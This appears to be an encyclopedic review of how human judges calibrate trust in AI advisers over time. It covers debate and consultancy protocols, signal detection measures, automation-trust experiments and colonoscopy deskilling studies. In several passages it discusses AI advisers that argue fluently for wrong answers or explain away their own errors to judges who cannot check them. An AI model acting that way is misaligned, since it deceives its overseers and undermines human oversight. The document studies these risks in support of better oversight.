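# How human judges recalibrate trust in AI arguments across repeated exposures

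## The judge's task and what it means to recalibrate trust

Several methods of training and supervising artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a person, the judge, who reads an argument produced by an AI system, the adviser, and decides whether to accept its conclusion. In experiments, the adviser may also be a human expert. Judges work on questions they could not easily settle alone, so they rely on the argument itself and, after the first few cases, on what they remember of the adviser's earlier arguments. Recalibrating trust means revising one's expectation of an adviser based on that experience.

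Language models make trust harder to recalibrate because they can write as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right, and people tend to take fluency (the ease with which they read and understand a text) as a sign of truth. A judge who sees hundreds of such arguments might learn to ignore the fluency and find the flawed step, or might just become harder to convince of anything. In either case the judge follows the AI less often, so the two changes look alike at first.

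### Why AI training asks people for verdicts

Developers ask for verdicts because they cannot write down what they want as rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that human values are too entangled with facts about the world for anyone to state them fully, but that people can often say which of two outcomes is better once they see both. So developers collect many such answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the AI system to produce whatever the reward model predicts people will prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

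How difficult judging is depends on the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip but can recognise a good one. Answers are harder still to judge when their flaws are too subtle for a person to find unaided. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

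Debate is a proposed remedy in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to think of the passport problem, only to recognise the force of each point once a debater has made it. The whole proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.

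"AI safety via debate" also gives a theoretical result that replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as problems grow). Under optimal play, debate lets such a judge settle any problem in the class PSPACE, whereas judging a single unopposed answer reaches only the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The replacement matters for the study of trust because the algorithm is a fixed function, so the same debate gets the same verdict every time. A person who has judged three hundred debates has formed opinions about the debaters, and may decide the next debate differently than they would have on their first day.

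Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues, who named the protocol, assigned the adviser the correct answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of learning from human feedback, in which an articulate expert may be misleading the judge and no opponent is there to object. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the adviser had read and the judge had not, and the adviser could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges therefore had almost no prior knowledge to rely on, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

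The even split simplifies the arithmetic, but it also makes the adviser far less reliable than a real assistant probably is. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat. The paper also tests an "open" version, in which the adviser chooses the answer it will defend. The judges were language models, so the results provide little evidence about how people learn, but the design change matters for people too. An adviser's track record can help a judge decide whether to trust it in the next case if the adviser chooses its own side, but not if a coin flip assigns it.

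People also judge AI systems already in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Under its most demanding standard, the overseer must intervene when outputs are wrong and trust them when they are sound. A radiologist reviewing an AI system's findings on a head scan has, in this respect, the same job as the judge of a consultancy.

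### Why the same judges come back

Several pressures encourage organisations to reuse judges. An organisation could in principle hire a new judge for every question, but it would then lose the benefits of recalibration along with the risks.

Judges differ in skill. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate extends the reach of strong judges but magnifies the biases of weak ones, perhaps with a threshold of ability between success and failure. The paper offers no data for this intuition, but it finds encouragement in research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who beat many professionals at predicting world events and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one to two years later. If "superjudges" exist, it would be useful to find, train and retain them. Whether skill at judging carries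 over from one subject to another is an important question that the paper leaves to experiment.

Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce for people to judge every debate, and proposed training a model to predict the verdicts. A small group of people can then supply the training signal for a very large number of debates, so a habit the group picks up can affect many verdicts. For deployed systems, Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to designate particular people for oversight and train them.

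Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges, and collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, or about 22 verdicts per participant. After each session, the researchers showed participants the correct answer. They provided this outcome feedback so that judges could adjust their strategy after a mistake, but warned that it will not necessarily be available once a debate system is in use.

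### Trust, reliance and confidence

A judge's trust in an AI is distinct from reliance on it, which is behaviour. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people deal with autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is exposed to loss. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than doing the job by hand. People may also rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who thought aloud while choosing between human experts and AI systems trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more, apparently because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. This evidence comes from interviews and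 think-aloud sessions, so it shows that trust and reliance can differ but not how often they do.

A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of verdicts. The simplest measure of reliance from that record is the compliance rate, the share of cases in which the judge ends on the answer the adviser argued for, but it does not distinguish between following correct and incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure that combines agreement with correct and incorrect advice.

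Even a count of correct final answers can overstate how well a judge tells good advice from bad. A person who already had the right answer and then received advice confirming it ends up correct without having to make that distinction. Many experiments therefore record an answer both before and after the advice, and some score only the cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Weight of advice, a measure of how far a person's estimate moves towards the adviser's, uses the same before-and-after comparison. Raees and Papangelis also note that most of the experiments treat reliance as fixed, and that its development over time remains under-explored. This is the larger gap for anyone interested in long-serving judges.

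Calibration has two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. Lee and See use it for the fit between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They add that trust can be more or less specific, from trust in particular functions to trust in the machine as a whole. A judge with specific trust might believe an adviser's quotations but doubt its arithmetic.

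In the narrower sense, a judge is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured the mismatch by grouping verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. To discourage judges from overstating their confidence, they scored each one by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring the penalty, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 for reporting 70% and −1.10 for reporting 90%.

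A judge can be well calibrated in this sense without being accurate. If the adviser is right half the time, a judge who tosses a coin and reports 50% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated but contributes nothing. Someone who is right 85% of the time and always claims 99% confidence is much more useful, despite being badly calibrated. Experience could improve calibration or accuracy alone. For example, a judge might learn to report less confidence on some questions while still choosing the same answers.

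### Two ways for reliance to fall

Suppose a judge who has worked with one AI adviser for months now accepts fewer of its arguments. To find out what has changed, researchers borrow signal detection theory from psychology, which separates how well an observer can detect something from how ready the observer is to report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed using it to think about people who look for errors in AI outputs (*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, 2024), and Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied it to data on advice (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026).

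The theory imagines that each argument leaves the judge with some overall impression of strength. Right arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but both kinds vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The judge accepts every argument whose impression exceeds a certain level, the acceptance threshold. Let H be the share of right arguments that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong arguments that the judge accepts. The function z turns a rate into a score on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. In the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives:

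d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d', measures discrimination as the distance between the two bell curves in units of their spread. It is zero for a judge who accepts right and wrong arguments equally often. The criterion c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. The formulas assume that the curves have equal spread. They also need a reasonable number of right and wrong arguments per judge, because z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and a judge who has seen five cases will often produce such rates.

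An invented example shows the difference. Four judges each hear 50 right arguments and 50 wrong ones. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong argument means choosing the right answer. The last column is calculated with the same acceptance rates for each judge, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| Judge | Right arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | d' | c | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 95% |
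|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 88% |
| Moderate | 37 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 74% | 74% |
| Strict | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70% | 52% |
| Discerning | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% | 89.5% |

The lenient judge accepts 45 right arguments and rejects 25 wrong ones, for 70 correct verdicts in 100. If experience makes this judge warier but no better at spotting wrong arguments, the threshold moves and d' stays the same (the small difference in the table is due to rounding). Some extra wariness helps, and the moderate judge gets 74 verdicts right. The strict judge is warier still and drops back to 70, rejecting 45 of the 50 wrong arguments but also half of the right ones. The discerning judge has become better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. This judge accepts as many right arguments as the lenient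 judge and far fewer wrong ones, and gets 85 verdicts right.

Compliance rates would hide most of the difference between these judges. The moderate judge follows the adviser in 50 of 100 cases and the discerning judge in 55, a gap few experiments could detect, but their accuracy differs by eleven percentage points.

When the AI is right 95% of the time, being warier makes a judge less accurate. The lenient judge's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 88%, and the moderate judge's, calculated the same way, is 74%. Moving from the lenient to the moderate threshold, which raised accuracy by four points under the even split, now lowers it by fourteen. The strict judge is barely more accurate than a coin flip. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time, more often than any of the four judges.

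That would be an argument for rubber-stamping only if all mistakes were equally harmful. In 1,000 arguments from such an AI, the moderate judge rejects 12 more wrong ones than the lenient judge, but also 152 more right ones. Moderate judging is therefore better if accepting a wrong argument does more than about thirteen times the harm of rejecting a right one. That seems quite possible when the judge is deciding whether to permit an irreversible action, but it is hard to believe when the judge is grading routine answers.

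Excessive strictness occurs in practice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions about subjects such as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. With these pooled rates, the formulas give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strict threshold. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the strictness reduced accuracy. In one dataset, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so taking more advice would have helped. Most of this advice was only a label or a probability, though, and a judge who reads a well-written argument for an answer may well start out too lenient.

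Training can in principle move either quantity. Psychologists have tested games and short videos that teach people the tricks of misinformation, but this training could also lead people to call everything false. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 such experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, with no general increase in suspicion. Judging news items is different from judging arguments from the same adviser over time, but the result shows that people can become more discerning without becoming more sceptical overall.

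Debate is different because a judge who must choose between two opposing answers cannot reject both. Accepting the wrong argument and rejecting the right one are the same act, so F equals 1 − H and c is zero whatever the judge does. General wariness towards AI debaters therefore cannot show up in the verdict, though it may show up in lower stated confidence or in longer sessions before the judge commits.

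### The adviser and the argument

Source discounting means giving less weight to everything an adviser says because of who or what it is, or because of its record. Argument scrutiny means accepting or rejecting a particular argument on its content. The hypotheses in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) allowed for both, since a bad record might prompt people to think harder about the claim or might serve as a cue they use instead of thinking about it.

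A judge might catch an adviser in a serious error one day and reject a sound proof from the same adviser the next. Whether the judge has reasoned badly depends on how well they can read proofs. If they cannot follow the proof at all, the adviser's record is almost the only evidence they have, and they can legitimately count the earlier error against the proof. A judge who can check every step does not need the record, because whether the steps hold does not depend on who wrote them.

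Most judges are somewhere in between, and the example above gives a rough answer for them. The discerning judge's reading passes 90% of right arguments and 20% of wrong ones. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, an argument that passes this reading has about a 99% chance of being sound. If yesterday's error lowers the estimate of the adviser's reliability to 90%, a large drop for one mistake, the chance is still about 98%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this judge should overrule a favourable reading only if they believe the adviser is wrong more than 82% of the time. For the lenient judge, whose reading passes half of all wrong arguments, the figure is about 64%. Weaker readers therefore have better reason to rely on the adviser's record, but a single error doesn't come close to justifying the rejection for either judge.

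An adviser's past error is more useful for deciding what to check in a new argument than for deciding whether that argument is right. If the adviser went wrong yesterday by dividing by a quantity that could be zero, the judge can look for the same mistake in today's proof and still judge the proof on its content.

Source discounting lowers H and F together, while better scrutiny lowers F and leaves H roughly unchanged. This test can fail when advisers differ in reliability. Suppose two advisers give 50 arguments each, one is right 45 times and the other 5 times, and a judge accepts everything from the first and nothing from the second without reading any of the arguments. The pooled verdicts have an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.1, which gives a d' of 2.56 and 90% accuracy, better than the discerning judge's results. Yet within each adviser's arguments, the verdicts do not distinguish right from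 wrong at all. Experimenters who use several advisers therefore have to compute d' for each one before crediting the judge with scrutiny. When both sides of a debate come from copies of one model, the judge has no better source to prefer, so any improvement in the verdicts has to come from the arguments.

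## How trust in machines changes as people see them succeed and fail

Engineering psychologists studied how people revise their trust in machines long before people had to judge arguments written by AI. They gave operators an automatic system, made it fail at chosen moments, and recorded trust and reliance over many trials. The operators had no arguments to weigh, so these experiments mostly concern source discounting.

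### Faults in a simulated factory

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and faults sometimes disturbed the plant. Lee and Moray used regression to find what affected operators' trust, then fitted a time-series equation to describe how that trust changed over later trials.

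*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis covering four experiments on the same kind of plant, found that both brief and lasting faults affected trust over several trials. What operators did depended partly on trust and partly on how well they thought they could run the plant themselves. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. An operator with little confidence in their own manual control may therefore keep using a machine they no longer trust, as may the many judges of AI arguments who have little confidence in their own assessments.

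*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two further experiments on a simulated plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Otherwise trust changed little with experience. Operators used the automation they trusted and checked it less.

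If judges behave like these operators, a wrong date in an otherwise sound argument could lower their trust in the adviser more than it should and make them doubt the same adviser's quotations. It is harder to predict whether the distrust would extend to a second AI debater, because two copies of one model are separate debaters but share the same weaknesses.

A later study did not support Muir and Moray's proposal that trust rests first on faith that the machine will cope, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than the original operators had. FORRT, an open-science project with an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as a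 failure. The proposed order of stages therefore deserves little weight. The drop in trust after a failure has much better support, since researchers have also found it with other machines.

The pattern also appears with human partners. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners doing the same job in two simulated process-control experiments. The first experiment found the same kind of link between trust and handing over tasks in both cases, but the link was weaker for human partners. For an AI system that writes like a person, the strength of the link might fall somewhere in between, though neither experiment tested this.

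### High expectations and visible errors

People often expect a new machine to perform well, which makes its first errors stand out. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Later researchers used the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

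Explaining why the aid might make mistakes prevented much of this loss. Students given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. The results look more like a lower threshold for accepting the aid's advice, with errors seeming normal and therefore forgivable, than like better discrimination. An explanation could in principle improve discrimination by helping people recognise when an aid is likely to be wrong.

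Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, found a similar effect in automated driving. Drivers' trust fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car kept working without error. Telling drivers about possible malfunctions beforehand prevented the fall. The warning was useful if the car was dependable, since one expected malfunction is weak evidence against a good system, but a warning alone cannot show whether the car is dependable.

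### A model of trust, trial by trial

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that predicts one person's trust from a machine's record. Trust is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The model represents it with a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

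trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight s to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial expectations. Four numbers therefore describe each person: the two starting values and the two weights.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose someone with those weights starts at α = 60 and β = 40, invented values for a mildly favourable first impression, and then watches a machine get four out of five tasks right.

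| Trial | Outcome | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | 40 | 0.600 |
| 1 | Success | 80 | 40 | 0.667 |
| 2 | Success | 100 | 40 | 0.714 |
| 3 | Failure | 100 | 90 | 0.526 |
| 4 | Success | 120 | 90 | 0.571 |
| 5 | Success | 140 | 90 | 0.609 |

After four successes and one failure, trust is almost exactly where it began.

Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments. One is continuity, meaning that each trial adjusts the values left by the trial before, so the failure on trial 3 still lowers trust on trial 5.

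Failures usually count for more than successes. The failure lowered trust by 0.188, while the success just before it had raised trust by only 0.048. It would take seven successes in a row after the failure to bring trust back above 0.714. The imbalance depends partly on how much trust there is to lose, because someone who already expects the machine to fail learns little from another failure. With these weights and α + β at 140, a success moves trust more than a failure does once trust is below about 0.32.

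The last regularity is stabilisation. As experience accumulates, α and β grow, and a single outcome changes their ratio less. After 100 trials with a machine that is right 80% of the time, this person's trust would be 0.615, and another failure would lower it by only 0.011. If the machine has a constant reliability r, trust settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If the weights are equal, this is r, and trust ends up matching reliability. With weights of 20 and 50, it is 0.615 for a machine that is right 80% of the time and 0.884 for one that is right 95% of the time. Trust that settles below reliability is not necessarily undertrust, because a trust rating may not be an estimate of reliability. Someone can believe that a machine is right 80% of the time and still rate their trust at 0.6 because its failures are serious.

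Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats. The drones gave automatic warnings that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the machine's record, that person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials, using the other 38 people's data to set the model's initial assumptions. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. For most participants, a failure had a larger fitted weight than a success.

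The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed it closely, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four people reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did. An organisation that averaged its judges' ratings would miss such people, who are the least likely to learn from an adviser's record.

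Stabilisation could cause trouble for long-serving judges when the adviser changes. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, but developers replace AI systems regularly. Suppose the person who has seen 100 trials at 80% now gets a machine that is right only half the time. After 20 more trials, Guo and Yang's model predicts trust of 0.547. For a newcomer with the same weights and starting values who saw only those 20 trials, it predicts 0.325, much nearer the long-run value of 0.286. The experienced judge adjusts more slowly because the model counts old trials as heavily as recent ones. If people give recent trials more weight, they will adjust faster than this, but Guo and Yang's data cover only about an hour of use, which is too little to establish how much faster.

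### Complacency after good service

Much of this work concerns people who lose too much trust after a failure. The opposite danger is complacency, in which a person checks a reliable system so little that they miss its occasional failures. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the aid did not report it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains complacency and automation bias largely in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In experiments covered by the review, people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied. Both experts and novices were susceptible to complacency, and simple practice did not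 overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

This suggests that judges may not overcome the problem with experience. A judge can know that an adviser is wrong one time in twenty and still not be reading closely when the error comes. Competing tasks are less of an issue for someone who reads one argument at a time than for a pilot or plant operator. But a judge with hundreds of arguments to read must also decide how much attention each one deserves, and a long run of sound arguments gives them a reason to skim.

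Complacency can also sustain itself. Muir and Moray found less monitoring where trust was higher, and people who monitor less notice fewer failures, so they have less reason to lower their trust. Guo and Yang's model can show how large this effect could be if we change it so that the person notices only some failures and counts the rest as successes. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, with the same weights of 20 and 50, trust settles at 0.783 if the person notices every failure, 0.884 if they notice half, and 0.951 if they notice a fifth. Once they miss more than about 57% of failures, their trust exceeds the machine's actual reliability, even though each failure they notice counts two and a half times as much as a success.

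Checking a reliable system less can be reasonable, since it frees attention for other uses. But as people check less, their own record of the system becomes less accurate, so they have no good way to tell when they are checking too little. People also tend to miss rare targets for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Skill after months of working with AI

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. Evidence covering months comes from doctors who use AI to mark suspected bowel polyps on the screen during colonoscopies, though it concerns their skill rather than their stated trust. A common measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth.

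Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

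Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The six-point loss is substantial compared with the 8.1-point gain from using the software in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

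The comparison was not randomised, so other explanations are possible. In comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might account for some of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates. AI could have caused that pattern, but so could regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

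A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

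| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their rate was also higher afterwards than before, but mostly because of which doctors did the examinations rather than because of learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, and all three had started with detection rates below the group's average. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before AI (an odds ratio of 1.03). That figure does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and had different reasons for the examination. The trial could also have missed a modest change because some doctors did so few examinations. The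 software had no significant effect on the experienced doctors at any stage.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the software had been removed. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. They also mention earlier research in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used the software. If the Polish result is real, the doctors may have kept this habit of scanning less when they worked unaided, without losing the ability to recognise a polyp.

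Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a centre that used AI in some examinations, and found that their detection without AI did not decline. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI.

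The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak, and the evidence for a temporary decline comes from a single observational study. A temporary decline would matter more for judges of AI arguments, because they rarely stop using AI permanently but may have to switch on the same day between questions with an AI argument and questions without one.

### From alarms to arguments

Guo and Yang's model assumes that each outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns it immediately after the task. An operator usually finds out quickly whether an alarm was right, but a judge of arguments may never learn the outcome. An argument can also be partly right, for instance when one step is wrong but the conclusion is true, and it is unclear whether that should count for or against the adviser.

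Without outcome feedback, judges can judge the adviser's record only by their own verdicts. Suppose they count each argument they accept as a success, with a weight of 20, and each one they reject as a failure, with a weight of 50, and that the adviser is right 95% of the time. The lenient judge from the earlier example, who accepts 90% of right arguments and 50% of wrong ones, would settle at a trust of 0.75. The strict judge, who accepts 50% of right arguments and 10% of wrong ones, would settle at 0.27. With outcome feedback, both would settle at 0.88. The strict judge's low trust would come mainly from rejecting right arguments, and it might make them even stricter.

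Arguments also differ from alarms in why errors go unnoticed. An operator misses a failure mostly because they were not looking, but a judge can read every line of a wrong argument and still accept it because its reasons seem good. The most harmful errors are therefore also the least likely to lower the judge's trust. Reading more carefully helps only if the judge can find the flaw.

Even when a judge notices an error, the adviser can explain it away. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students became more willing to rely on an aid when they knew why it might err, even when it did not deserve their trust. The experimenters supplied that explanation, but an AI adviser can write its own in response to the judge's objection, saying that the error was minor and does not change the conclusion. Sometimes that will be true, and the judge will be right to forgive a harmless error like those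 that made operators in Muir and Moray's study lose trust in the automation. But a judge who cannot check the explanation has much the same problem they had with the original argument.

The link between trust and monitoring is more likely to carry over. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. A judge who has caught an adviser in an error may likewise read its next argument more closely. Distrust of the source would then lead to better scrutiny of the argument instead of replacing it. But Lee also found that certain patterns of monitoring went with poor control of the plant, so looking more often does not guarantee better results.

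## How people learn which adviser to follow

Operators in the automation experiments mostly chose between using a machine and doing the job themselves. People given advice can also move their own answer part of the way towards it, so psychologists measure how far they move. The advice in the psychologists' experiments is usually an answer without an argument, so the results show more about how people learn about advisers than about how they learn to judge arguments.

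### Measuring the effect of advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, the judge answers a question, sees the adviser's answer and then answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, the adviser says 170, and the judge changes the guess to 156. The judge has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier studies in which people moved 30% to 35% of the way on average. If the adviser is another person picked at random, judges would usually do better to move halfway, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. Psychologists call this shortfall egocentric discounting.

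The measure fails when the advice matches the judge's first answer, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers therefore lose the cases in which advice confirms what the judge already thought, although such advice can still have an effect. According to *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), judges become more confident after advice whether or not they take it, while reports conflict on whether they become more accurate. A small gap between the judge's first answer and the advice can also inflate the measure. A judge who goes from 168 to 175 after hearing 170 has a weight of 3.5. Logg and colleagues replaced values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, so someone who moved away from the advice counts as having ignored it.

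The average weight judges give to advice can also fail to match what any individual judge did. If 30% of judges adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, the average is 0.3, the same as if everyone had moved 30% of the way. *Right, No Matter Why* mentions a study that found a similar split. For questions with two possible answers, the usual kind in debate and consultancy, researchers need another measure, such as the change in the judge's confidence or how often the judge switches to the adviser's answer.

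### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and one of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They quickly formed a view of an adviser and then revised it asymmetrically, which suggests that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

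Operators' trust in machines follows a similar pattern. Some asymmetry between the effects of right and wrong answers is reasonable. A judge might think an adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time. One right answer should raise the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 64%. One wrong answer should lower it from 50% to 17%, and it would then take three right answers in a row to bring it back above 50%. Errors are more informative here because good advisers rarely make them. Whether real judges overreact to errors depends on which kinds of adviser they have reason to expect.

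This calculation assumes that the judge finds out when the adviser is wrong. *Right, No Matter Why* reports that even without this feedback, people revise an adviser's reputation based on whether the advice seems plausible. The judge's own opinion is the obvious standard for deciding what is plausible.

### Agreement as a stand-in for the truth

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed that people who get no feedback on outcomes trust advisers who agree with them, especially on questions where they feel sure. Under some conditions, this is a sound way to learn which advisers to trust.

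The reasoning starts from the premise that the judge is right more often than chance. It also requires the adviser's errors to be independent of the judge's. If the question has two possible answers, the two of them agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. For a judge with accuracy a and an adviser with accuracy b, it follows that

rate of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An adviser's rate of agreement with the judge rises by 2a − 1 points for every point of accuracy the adviser gains, where a is the judge's own accuracy. If the judge is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with the judge on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The judge can therefore rank the two correctly by how often each agrees with the judge's own answers, without learning which answers are correct. But a judge who treats the agreement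 rate as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate both advisers.

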